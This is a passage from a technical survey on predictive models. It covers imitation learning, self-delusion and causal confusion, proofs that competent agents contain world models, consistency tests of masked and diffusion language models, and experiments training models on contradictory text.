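In the cup example, the cup rises 87.5% of the time. The operator gripped the handle in 97.7% of the cases where the cup rose and 36% of the cases where it stayed down. A future-first imitator therefore samples a rising cup with probability 0.875 and then almost always grips the handle. With probability 0.125 it samples a failure and then usually picks the grip associated with failure. Its total probability of gripping the handle is $0.855+0.045=0.9$, the same as the operator's.

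The proof assumes unlimited data and perfect training. In practice, predicting the future may help a model learn from less data or make use of video, and Yu doesn't dispute this. The equivalence also fails if the system selects among the futures it predicts. A system that always chose the most likely future would grip the handle 97.7% of the time and do better than the operator.

Zhu notes that people use the term "world model" both for models of how an environment changes and for models that generate futures and actions together. The label therefore doesn't show whether a system compares the effects of different actions.

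### What a planner needs to know

The cup rises after 95% of handle grips and 20% of rim grips, so a planner that can predict this will always use the handle. It will succeed 95% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the operator. A prediction that doesn't depend on the action can't guide this choice, because it gives the cup an 87.5% chance of rising with either grip.

The missing number, the probability that the cup rises given a handle grip, can be calculated from the two parts of a future-first imitator. By Bayes' rule, it is $0.875\times0.977/0.9=0.95$. So a perfectly trained imitator can contain a good predictive model of the cup that its way of choosing actions doesn't use. To use that model, a designer would have to make the system fix each candidate action in turn and compare the predicted results.

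But 0.95 is only the frequency with which cups rose when the operator chose the handle. Yu lists three standard conditions under which such a frequency equals the effect of the action:

- Consistency: the recorded outcome is the one that this action would produce if someone set it from outside.
- No hidden confounding: once the history is known, nothing outside the record influences both the action and the outcome.
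- Positivity: the demonstrator sometimes took each candidate action in each situation the planner will consider.

Positivity fails if a demonstrator with two buttons only presses the left one. The recordings are then the same whether the right button rings a bell or does nothing. Hidden confounding can be just as damaging, even when the demonstrator presses both buttons. Suppose a lamp that the recording doesn't show is lit half the time, and the demonstrator presses the right button when it is lit and the left button when it is dark. The bell rings after every right press and never after a left one. Either the right button or the lamp's circuit could be ringing the bell. Pressing the right button at random times, regardless of the lamp, would ring the bell every time in the first case and half the time in the second, but no amount of recorded data can distinguish the two cases.

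Yu also calculates how much reward is lost because of this ignorance. Suppose the left button always gives a reward of 0.5, while the right one gives 1 on some machines and 0 on others, and the demonstrator always presses left. An imitator does the same, and loses 0.5 compared with the best choice if the right button gives 1. Using only the recordings, the strategy with the smallest worst-case loss is to press each button half the time, which loses 0.25 on average on either machine. A single press of the right button would show which kind of machine it is and reduce the loss to zero.

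A model that takes actions as inputs can still learn the wrong causes. *Do-JEPA* (2026) studies latent predictors of this kind that learn from logged data. If a hidden cause affects both the logged actions and the scene, such a model can fit the logs by attributing effects to the wrong variable, and this mistake won't show up in its prediction error. In a synthetic test, the model with the lowest prediction error had not learned where in the scene an action takes effect.

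### The prize-or-frog game

Hidden information causes another problem when a model acts on its own predictions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with a game in which one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

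A perfect model of these records gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert has opened box 1, the model predicts with certainty that it contains the prize. Both predictions are correct. Suppose the model then plays the game itself, with no information about the boxes. It picks box 1 at random, adds this to the record and predicts what the box contains. Because the record looks like one of the expert's games, the model again predicts the prize with certainty, although the true probability is 1/2.

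The error is in what the model infers about the hidden location $\theta$ from the choice $a$. For an expert's choice, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta=1\mid a=1)=\frac{1\times\frac12}{1\times\frac12+0\times\frac12}=1,$$

where the 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and in box 2. The model's random choice doesn't depend on where the prize is, so these two factors have to go. Treating the choice as an intervention removes them:

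$$P(\theta=1\mid \mathrm{do}(a=1))=\tfrac12,\qquad P(\text{prize}\mid \mathrm{do}(a=1))=1\times\tfrac12+0\times\tfrac12=\tfrac12.$$

The correction requires knowing what causes what. If a stagehand had put the prize in whichever box the expert named, the records would be identical, but it would be right to predict the prize with certainty.

Ortega and colleagues call this mistake self-delusion. The model's probabilities are coherent, since they all come from one joint distribution and so would pass de Finetti's test. But they are inaccurate when the model itself plays, because that distribution correctly describes only games that the expert plays.

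Self-delusion can also make a model more confident in an action that has just failed. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that doesn't know which arm is best starts by giving each a probability of 0.2. Suppose it pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as an expert's, the pull alone raises its probability that arm 3 is best to 0.6, and the failure lowers this only to 0.33, still up from the original 0.2. If it treats the pull as an intervention, the probability falls to 0.08. In three simulated runs of twenty pulls each, the self-deluded model settled on a wrong arm twice. The model that treated its pulls as interventions was pulling the best arm almost every time by the end of all three runs.

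A chatbot can make the same mistake with its own words. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In its training text, people who named a paper's author usually knew who it was, so the model may treat its guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and build on it in later sentences.

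### How much self-delusion matters, and how to reduce it

Self-delusion does little harm when the model's observations largely reveal the hidden fact. A driving model that can see the road has less need to infer a bend from its own steering. Self-delusion does the most harm when the observations are ambiguous and the model can't collect more.

One remedy is to keep an expert available during training. The model acts, the expert says what they would have done at that point, and training moves the model toward that answer. Ortega and colleagues explain why recordings can't replace the expert. If the model opens box 2 in a game where the expert opened box 1, the rest of that recording no longer applies. Switching to a recording in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was in a different place in that game. More recordings of the same kind would have the same flaw.

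Another remedy is to retrain the model on the results of its own actions. Douglas and colleagues tested this on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings of ten switches never changed, while those of the other five were random in every game. The experts in the training data always knew the full code, so the model learned that the lock opens once an expert has finished setting the switches. When it played by itself, it wrongly expected the lock to open once it had finished setting them. After retraining, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate at opening the lock rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, as one would expect, since it still didn't know the five random settings.

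Douglas and colleagues also describe a model whose predictions about its own future moves are wrong. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. A model learns from players who choose at random, and its designers then ask it for the moves of a winning player. Random players who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, so two thirds of the winners started with a heart. The model therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time. Yet if it started with a diamond, it would choose two more and win, because every winner who started with a diamond did so.

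The model thus chooses its first card as if a random player would choose the other two. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence, and prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own winning games removes it in the limit. In this game, the probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. The model now learns from the results of its own actions, which goes beyond imitating a fixed set of demonstrations.

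### Causal confusion

An imitator can also go wrong when the record contains everything it needs. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive by copying a person. One receives camera images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the network without the dashboard drives well, because the other has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

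The brake light is an effect of braking, but it predicts braking in the next frame very well. If the driver brakes for 50 frames at a time, the light is already on in 49 of them. The network can ignore pedestrians and still be wrong only in the frame where braking begins. Once the network drives by itself, though, the light never comes on, because the network brakes only when the light is already on.

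Testing the network on more recordings of the driver doesn't reveal the problem, because the light predicts braking in those recordings too. De Haan and colleagues reproduce earlier results from a realistic driving game. A model given the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without it, but it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). Results varied widely between runs, but the same pattern appeared in several simpler control tasks when the researchers added the previous action to the input.

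de Haan and colleagues fix this through intervention. They train a network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by asking the expert about selected situations or by trying out different versions and comparing their rewards. Turning the brake light on by hand would show at once that it doesn't make the driver brake.

Ortega and colleagues treat self-delusion as separate from the problems that confounded observations cause. By contrast, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) puts self-delusion and causal confusion in one framework and attributes both to a hidden common cause. In the driving case, this cause is a hazard on the road, which makes the driver brake and so turns on the brake light. Better learning can fix causal confusion if the hazard is visible, because a perfect imitator also gets the first frame of braking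 right. Self-delusion, however, remains even when the model has learned the records perfectly.

### Agents that must contain a world model

The results so far show that a model can imitate actions while encoding little about the world. By contrast, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must encode an accurate model of its environment, regardless of how it was trained.

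They assume an environment with finitely many states, fixed rules and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the state fully and chooses one definite action for each history and goal. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent is competent if, for every goal up to that depth,

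$$P(\text{success}\mid\text{agent})\ge(1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi}P(\text{success}\mid\pi),$$

where the maximum is over all possible ways of acting. With $\delta=0.1$, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent would.

Here a world model means a set of estimates $\hat p$ of the probability $p$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The proof extracts these estimates from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a sticky button works 30% of the time. A researcher tells a robot to press it 20 times and lets it choose between two goals, either that the button works at most $r$ times or that it works more than $r$ times. Each goal requires a different first move, so the robot's first move reveals which goal it chose.

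With $r=5$, the "at most" option succeeds with probability 0.42, so an optimal robot chooses "more than". With $r=6$, "at most" succeeds with probability 0.61, and the robot changes sides. From this change alone, the researcher can infer that the button works between about 28% and 33% of the time. More presses narrow the range. An imperfect robot may change sides a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise, and the error is at most

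$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $p=0.3$ and $\delta=0.1$, the bound is 0.068 at depth 101 and 0.022 at depth 1,001.

This kind of competence also implies that the probability estimates are approximately coherent. The true probabilities of all the states that could follow an action add up to 1, so estimates close to them must add up to nearly 1.

The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan or would answer questions about the button consistently. The theorem also applies only to agents that pursue goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that is optimal only for immediate results need not encode any transition probabilities, since it only has to know which action is most likely to work.

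Competence at every goal is a demanding assumption. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal will violate any fixed $\delta$ below 1 at some depth. The paper therefore derives a separate guarantee for each transition, based on goals that isolate it. An agent can have an accurate model of logging in to a website, for example, and a poor model of everything else. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the researchers' method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error as long as the agents did well on average.

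### Randomness and partial observation

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't see the full state. For random agents, the proof requires $\delta$ to be below 1/2, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would always succeed at least half as often as the best agent. Its choices would reveal nothing about the button. Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough, such as one unbroken run of successes against one unbroken run of failures.

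The extension to partial observation is weaker than it sounds, because an agent could satisfy it in a world where every state looks the same. The agent would make the right first move, then wander at random until it had pressed the button often enough, without knowing that it had succeeded. This works because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit, so the agent only has to know which bet is better. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent in such a world would not need to know the transition probabilities.

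### Why an imitator may not qualify

The theorem assumes a competent agent, but action prediction only trains a model to act like the demonstrator. A model that perfectly imitates a clumsy operator will be clumsy, and one that perfectly imitates a skilled specialist may be competent only at the recorded tasks. For example, if nobody in the data ever tried to make a button work at most six times in twenty, the model's response to that goal doesn't affect its loss.

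Better training on the same recordings wouldn't be enough, as the two payout machines show. An agent competent at goals that involve the right button would have to act differently on the machine where that button pays 1 than on the one where it pays 0. But the demonstrator never pressed it, so the recordings from the two machines are identical, and an imitator that learns from them acts the same way on both.

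The theorem applies to a perfect imitator if the demonstrator was competent at the whole range of goals, the recordings cover those goals, and they include everything the demonstrator relied on. The imitator is then as competent as the demonstrator. The range does not have to be enormous, because the proof by Richens and colleagues uses only about $n$ carefully chosen goals to estimate each transition. But ordinary demonstrations are unlikely to include those goals, so the imitator would have to generalize to them from others.

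## Tests of whether masked models' predictions fit together

A perfect masked predictor's probabilities would all fit one joint distribution. Since 2023, researchers have measured how far trained models fall short of this. They take one text, collect a model's probabilities for it under different masks or in different orders, and check whether the results agree. The test doesn't require knowing the text's true probability.

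### Word pairs in RoBERTa

Young and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a better-trained successor to BERT, on text from the web. For each pair of neighboring words, they had another model propose alternatives, and kept those that formed a complete set of four with the original, as in the "Brown cats" example. They ended up with 7,431 sets.

Each set involves eight conditional probabilities, and under the Arnold–Press condition any seven of them determine the eighth. The researchers calculated one probability from the other seven and compared it with the one RoBERTa gave. The natural logarithms of the two differed by an average of 0.836 for the smaller version of RoBERTa and 0.792 for the larger one. A difference of 0.8 means that one value is about 2.2 times the other. Sometimes the calculated value was greater than 1, which is impossible for a probability.

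Individual predictions may be much better than the gap suggests, because it combines the errors in all eight. Eight errors of about 10% each would produce a gap of 0.8 if they were all in the same direction. Young and colleagues also call their method of building the sets "somewhat unprincipled" and expect that other sets could give different numbers. Still, the gaps are far too large to be rounding errors.

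### Different masks, different answers

Young and colleagues also looked for disagreements that change a model's answer. They gave UL2-20B, a masked model with 20 billion parameters, questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects. Normally the model receives the question followed by a blank for the answer. In one variation, they also blanked out the last few tokens of the question, then supplied them as the start of the model's output. In another, they did the same with several stretches elsewhere in the question.

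The model has received the same words in every variation by the time it predicts the answer, so its predictions would be identical if they were compatible. But two masking patterns favored different answers 14% of the time on average. Comparing more patterns revealed more disagreement only up to a point, and on some questions all ten patterns agreed.

Pooling the conflicting predictions made the model more accurate. Young and colleagues compared the probabilities from up to ten patterns and chose the answer with the highest single probability. For example, if the usual pattern gives the wrong answer 0.45 and the right one 0.40, but another pattern gives the right one 0.80, pooling picks the right answer. If the predictions had been compatible, pooling would have changed nothing. Pooling works if different patterns make different mistakes and if more confident predictions are right more often.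 Log loss encourages the second condition. Young and colleagues suggest that the patterns may draw on different knowledge. It probably also helped that they had chosen the patterns for their accuracy on separate questions.

Forcing predictions to agree helps less reliably. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* replaced BERT's predictions for pairs of words with those of the joint distribution that best fitted them. For single words in adjacent pairs, this lowered the larger BERT's perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss, where lower is better) from 10.42 to 9.64 on one dataset but raised it from 3.91 to 4.21 on another.

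### Filling two blanks in both orders

*CONTESTS* measured order curl on a larger scale. Wagner and colleagues blanked out two neighboring words, then calculated the probability of the original pair twice, once revealing the left word first and once revealing the right word first. They tested seven masked models and eleven models that generate text from left to right, using Wikipedia articles and about 2,000 news articles published after the models' training data ended.

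The order in which a model fills in masked words can greatly affect its predictions. In one news article, the words "authors James" were masked in the phrase "co-first authors James Pai". RoBERTa's top replacement was "year student" when it filled the left blank first and "president Ken" when it filled the right blank first.

In a statistical test, the differences leaned toward one order in all 18 models on Wikipedia and in 16 of them on news. The test can miss inconsistency, because a model would pass if its left-first probability was too high half the time and too low by the same amount the other half. Masked models came close to this pattern. Their differences centered near zero but varied widely. They varied even more on artificial sentences that were grammatical but mostly meaningless, which would be expected if incompatibility comes from poor learning of rare contexts.

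The left-to-right models often had larger typical differences. This is consistent with the proof that a next-token model defines one joint distribution. Wagner and colleagues had to give these models written instructions to fill in a blank, so each prediction came from a different prompt, and some of the models may not have followed the instructions well. Chat versions of Llama 2 were notably bad at predicting the original words.

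### Learning text forward, backward and shuffled

Luo and colleagues trained 27 versions of GPT-2 on the same 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers to compare models that learned the text in different orders. They combined three network sizes, three random starting points and three token orders: forward, backward and one fixed shuffle. They also corrected a problem in earlier comparisons, which had often left out a marker for the start of the text, so the forward and backward scores did not measure quite the same thing.

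On 9,413 held-out texts, the forward and backward models' perplexities correlated at about 0.995, but the forward models did slightly better, by 0.19 standard deviations (of the differences between texts) at the smallest size, 0.42 at the middle size and 0.67 at the largest. The shuffled models were more than two standard deviations worse than either. Luo and colleagues link this to how the networks distribute their attention, which in ordinary text favors nearby tokens.

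Each of these models defines a single joint distribution over strings, so its predictions about strings are consistent with one another. The experiment shows that the order of training affects which distribution a model learns, even though a perfect learner would learn the same one regardless of order.

### Masked diffusion models

These early results are now partly of historical interest, because next-token prediction became the standard way to generate text. But masked prediction has returned in masked diffusion models such as LLaDA and Dream. *From Interface to Inference* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers have scaled these models from 7 billion to 100 billion parameters.

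During training, BERT always had most of the text to work from. A masked diffusion model trains on every level of masking, from a single blank to nothing but blanks, so it can write a text from scratch. At each step it predicts a token for every blank, keeps one or more of these predictions, and repeats with the remaining blanks. Filling several blanks per step makes generation faster but introduces an error unrelated to incompatible predictions.

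### Why filling blanks together goes wrong

*Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a sentence ending in two blanks, which in the data are "San Diego" half the time and "New York" the other half. A perfect model gives "San" and "New" a probability of 0.5 each in the first blank, and "Diego" and "York" 0.5 each in the second. If it fills both blanks in one step, it draws the two words independently.

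| Result | Share of the data | One blank at a time, in either order | Both blanks at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| New York | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| San York | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| New Diego | 0% | 0% | 25% |

Filling one blank at a time avoids the problem because "San" is already in the model's input when it predicts the second word, so it gives "Diego" a probability of 1. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that, with a perfect predictor, filling the blanks one at a time gives exactly the right distribution, whatever the order.

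Always taking the most likely word doesn't solve the problem either. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the example "Harry Wars". If the data contained "Harry Potter" 40% of the time, "Star Wars" 35% and "Clone Wars" 25%, "Harry" would be the most likely first word and "Wars" the most likely second word. *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs* (2025) describes a similar mistake in a real model, LLaDA, which can write "brain brain" when "brain" is a plausible choice for two neighboring blanks.

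*Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) splits the error of a single step into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p(y_1,\dots,y_m)\,\Big\|\,\prod_i q(y_i)\Big)=\mathrm{TC}+\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y_i)\,\|\,q(y_i)\big).$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution of the missing tokens given the visible text, and $q$ is the model's prediction for each blank. The sum on the right measures how wrong the individual predictions are. TC, the total correlation, measures how much the missing tokens depend on each other. In the cities example the sum is 0, because every prediction is perfect, but TC is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. Better training can reduce the sum but not TC. *ParallelBench* (2025) therefore describes dependence between tokens as a limit on parallel filling that even the best possible model can't overcome.

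Filling both blanks at once makes the model's output inaccurate but not incoherent. The last column of the table adds up to 100% and is a valid joint distribution, but it doesn't match the distribution of the data. Kim therefore treats parallel filling and incompatible predictions as separate failures. The model in the cities example has zero order curl, but it still writes "San York" a quarter of the time if it fills both blanks at once. To detect incompatibility, researchers have to reveal tokens one at a time and compare the results across different orders.

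### How much the order matters

Researchers can score an existing text in a chosen order by hiding it, revealing its true tokens one by one, and adding up the log probabilities the model gives each token just before it is revealed. In *DUEL*, Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026) extend this to rules that choose the next blank based on the model's own predictions, such as always picking the blank it is most confident about. They prove that replaying such a rule gives the exact probability that a model using it would generate the text.

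Any single rule of this kind produces a coherent distribution over texts, for much the same reason that left-to-right generation does. But the same trained network gives different distributions under different rules, unless its predictions are compatible. So a masked diffusion model that always uses the same rule is as coherent over texts as a next-token model, and incoherence appears only when someone compares rules.

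*Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (Yao, 2026) reports the largest difference. Yao scored 1,000 web texts with LLaDA-2.1-mini, giving the model the first 32 tokens of each and hiding the next 128. The average log probability per token was −3.00 from left to right and −3.49 in the worst order, so each token was about 1.6 times less likely on average in the worst order.

That worst order always reveals the true token to which the model currently assigns the lowest probability. This requires knowing the text in advance, so no text generator could use it, and it selects the contexts in which the model most underestimates the true token's probability. However, Yao could change the order only within blocks of 32 tokens, so rearranging the whole text might have revealed larger differences.

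Practical rules for choosing which blanks to fill first give results that differ less, partly because the rules produce similar orders. Yao found that when LLaDA starts with its most confident predictions, it fills in text nearly from left to right. *From Interface to Inference* found that several 7-billion-parameter models wrote Python programs with much the same structure whether they worked from left to right or started with their most confident predictions. Filling the blanks in random order gave more varied programs.

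Even a perfect model can produce different outputs in different orders if it favors likely words, so such differences don't prove that a model's predictions are incompatible. *Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work* (2025) shows this with a set of counts, given here with words in place of its letters. Among 100 texts, 34 contain "red car", 21 "red van", 35 "blue car" and 10 "blue van". A model that always takes the most likely word and starts with the color picks "red" (55 against 45), then "car". If it starts with the vehicle, it picks "car" (69 against 31), then "blue" (35 against 34). Its probabilities are exactly right in both cases. The programs came from models set to strongly favor likely tokens, so this may explain some of their variety. Comparing probabilities for a fixed text, as Yao and Turok and colleagues do, avoids the problem.

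### From strings to beliefs

A model can fail these tests without having contradictory beliefs. For example, it might give "sofa" and "couch" different probabilities depending on which blank it fills first, even though its statements about furniture are all consistent. A model can also pass the tests and still contradict itself, as next-token models can. Young and colleagues likewise distinguish inconsistencies between token probabilities from a chatbot's sensitivity to how a question is worded.

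Multiple-choice tests come closer to measuring beliefs, because the strings being scored are answers to questions. Turok and colleagues gave LLaDA-8B six tests of reading and reasoning, and counted the candidate answer with the highest probability as its choice. It averaged 54.3% correct when they scored the answers in random orders, 56.8% when they started with the most confident predictions, and 58.5% when they went from left to right. On one reading test, accuracy rose from 55.4% to 65.1%. The random-order scores are estimates from 128 samples, so noise may explain some of the difference. But together with UL2's 14% disagreement, the result suggests that the belief a researcher reads from a masked model can depend on how they hide the text.

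Even perfect agreement here would show only that a model gives a stable answer to each question. These experiments don't compare its answers to different questions, so they can't show whether one answer contradicts something that follows from another.

### Scale and further training

Predictions made in different orders would agree if training were perfect, but *Reviving Any-Subset Autoregressive Models with Principled Parallel Sampling and Speculative Decoding* (2025) notes that this would generally take unlimited data and network capacity. There is only weak evidence that the disagreement shrinks as models improve.

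The larger RoBERTa was only slightly more consistent than the smaller one. Wagner and colleagues report that differences between orders varied less in larger masked models, but their regression across all the models suggests the opposite for masked models, of which they compared only seven. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the gap between forward and backward training grew with model size.

The best evidence comes from Turok and colleagues, who scored a series of masked diffusion models trained with increasing amounts of computation. The table gives the average log loss per token at the best model size for each amount of computation.

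| Training computation (10¹⁸ operations) | Random order | Left to right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.449 | 3.398 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 3.339 | 3.279 | 0.060 |
| 30 | 3.110 | 3.044 | 0.066 |
| 60 | 2.977 | 2.908 | 0.069 |
| 100 | 2.897 | 2.825 | 0.072 |

Both losses fell, but the difference between them grew. Small differences per token add up over a text. At 0.072 per token, a 100-token text is typically more than 1,000 times as likely when predicted from left to right as when predicted in a random order. LLaDA-8B, much larger than any model in the table, shows differences of about 0.05 to 0.08 between random and confidence-first orders on three other datasets.

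The losses in both columns include the same entropy, so the last column shows how much less accurate the models are in random orders. Left-to-right prediction improved a little faster. The difference would have to vanish as the models approached perfection, but these models were small by current standards and far from perfect. An average can also hide disagreements, since a model may give some texts a higher probability in a random order and others a lower one.

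Models can also be trained directly to reduce this disagreement. *Arbitrary Conditional Distributions with Energy* (2021) did this with a model that predicts any part of its data from any other part, though the data was not text. After further training that penalized differences between the probabilities it gave when predicting the same data in different orders, the model's probabilities agreed more closely, with almost no increase in average log loss. Stronger agreement was possible with a slight increase.

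## Experiments with contradictory training text

Ordinary training text contains too many contradictions to list, so it is hard to tell how a model has handled them. Researchers therefore write artificial texts in which they know which statements conflict and how often each one appears. They train models on these texts and check which of the conflicting statements the models assign higher probability.

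### Right and wrong solutions in equal numbers

Krestnikov generated 5,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions, covering arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appears twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with an error. In one version of the text the errors are random, such as simplifying $6x+15-4x$ to $2x+11$ instead of $2x+15$. In the other, every wrong solution to a given type of problem follows the same false rule, such as expanding $a(b+c)$ to $ab+c$. Krestnikov trained networks with 3.5 to 86 million parameters from scratch on each version. Right and wrong solutions are equally common, so a model that perfectly matched the data would split its probability evenly between them.

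Researchers usually test for a preference by counting how often a model gives the correct solution in a pair a higher probability than the wrong one. By this measure, Krestnikov's largest model favored the correct solution to 87.4% of the problems with random errors.

This comparison is biased toward the correct solution, because each problem has one correct solution but, on average, 12 possible wrong ones. Suppose a model has learned that half the solutions to a problem are wrong but can't predict which error will appear. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each of the 12 errors about 0.04. The correct solution wins every pairwise comparison, even though the model gives right and wrong answers the same total probability.

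Krestnikov avoids this bias by adding up the probabilities of all the errors that the problem generator could have produced:

$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{error}_i)}.$$

A model that reproduces the frequencies in the training text scores exactly 50%, regardless of how many errors are possible or how it divides its probability among them.

| Parameters | Pairs won by the correct solution, random errors | Correct solution's share, random errors | Correct solution's share, one false rule |
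|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution has 59.0% of the probability against random errors, and a second set of problems from a different generator gave 59.4%. This is a real advantage, but much smaller than the pairwise results suggest. The share measure itself rises to 77.6% if it counts only the one error that appeared in the training text.

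The smaller models' low shares may reflect poor arithmetic rather than a preference for errors, since a model that is bad at arithmetic gives some probability to wrong answers it has never seen. Krestnikov estimated the size of this effect by training models on text with no errors, where the share should be 100%. The share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but 64.1% at 3.5 million, so the smallest models could have a slight preference for correct solutions that this measure misses.

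When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, models of every size showed no preference for the correct solution. They favored it in slightly under 50% of pairs, mainly because the wrong solutions were a little shorter and models tend to assign shorter strings more probability. Among solutions of equal length, they favored the correct one in 46.7% to 49.3% of pairs. When the false rule was more common than the correct one, models favored the false solution. The smallest model did so in 72% of pairs when false solutions made up 60% of the text, and in 90% of pairs when they made up 80%. These pairwise results are unbiased because only one error is possible.

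Models also did not favor true text over consistent errors in ordinary prose. Krestnikov trained models on a mixture of real Wikipedia paragraphs and altered ones with consistent substitutions, such as "Japan" for "France" and "Tokyo" for "Paris". The models gave the real version of a paragraph a higher probability only 46 to 49% of the time.

### Errors that a model can predict

Models might reproduce correct answers rather than random errors because the errors take more information to store, or because the models can't predict them. To study the effect of predictability, Krestnikov kept the set of possible errors fixed and varied the rule for choosing among them in the training text. Each error added a wrong amount to the correct product. In the version that was easiest to learn, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the amount. For example, the product might always be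 4 too high when that number ended in 3. In harder versions, the amount depended on the last digits of two or three numbers, or on all the numbers in the problem.

| What determines the error | Correct solution's share, 474 million parameters | Correct solution's share, 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| All the numbers (models never learned this) | 54.8% | 54.6% |
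| Last digits of three numbers | 48.8% | not tested |
| Last digits of two numbers | 49.2% | not tested |
| Last digit of one number | 43.4% | 43.7% |

These shares come from problems that the models had not seen in training. The correct solution had an advantage only when the models couldn't predict the error. An error that depended on all the numbers wasn't random, but the models couldn't work out the pattern, so the result was much the same as for random errors. A single false rule again gave shares close to 50% (49.9% at 474 million parameters and 49.3% at 3.08 billion).

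Between the correct solution and the error that the pattern selected, the model still gave the correct solution 65.1% of the probability, so the 43.4% doesn't mean that it had adopted the false system. The model also gave a lot of probability to other errors, perhaps because it was less sure of the arithmetic, and this lowered the correct solution's share of the total. Krestnikov's saved results aren't enough to tell whether it was less sure. The versions also used different problems, so the models may not have been equally good at solving them.

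### What is left of the compression argument

These results weaken the argument that prediction training favors truth because one consistent account takes less space to store than many scattered errors. An earlier version of Krestnikov's paper claimed that models reject a false system more strongly when it takes more information to describe. Krestnikov has withdrawn this claim because the two experiments behind it relied on biased comparisons.

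In the first experiment, each error in the training text followed a false rule picked at random from a set. Increasing the number of rules from one to ten raised the correct solution's pairwise wins from 47% to 90%, but its share of the total probability fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. In the second experiment, the errors followed a single false rule that used a table of 1 to 64 numbers. At 86 million parameters, a longer table raised the correct solution's score against the one error in the text from 55.6% to 71.8%, but lowered its score against all possible errors from 55.6% to 51.3%. Adding rules or lengthening the table made it harder to predict which error would appear, and comparing the correct solution with just one error made this look like a preference for truth.

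Krestnikov also withdrew two claims. The first was that models favor consistent errors over correct solutions, a result caused by the difference in length. The second was that the advantage over random errors appears at every model size.

The finding that models don't resist consistent false rules has one exception. When the table contains a single number, the rule always adds the same amount to the first product, so the error is completely consistent. Yet the correct solution's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Unlike the other false rules, this one leaves the rest of the solution correct, but Krestnikov has not tested whether that explains the result.

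Random errors did worse than most consistent ones, as the compression argument implies, but longer false rules did not do worse than short ones. One could still defend the argument by saying that what matters is how much information it takes to record which error goes with which problem, and that none is needed when the error can be inferred from the problem. But such errors are also easier to predict, so these experiments can't separate compression from predictability. Predictability seems the simpler explanation, since it covers nearly all the results without assuming anything about storage.

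### Using one statement to predict the next

Krestnikov's problems are independent of each other, but each text used by Ravfogel and colleagues contains two facts that are either both correct or both random. Checking the first fact therefore helps a model predict the second. The researchers found that even a single-layer network learns to do this, and they worked out how.

Suppose a text gives the capital of France and then Churchill's nationality. The network represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers), and its one layer averages contributions from the words so far. A subject $x$, such as France, and an answer $y$, such as Paris, contribute

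$$-\alpha_1 e_x+\beta_1 u_{g(x)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)}-\beta_2 u_y.$$

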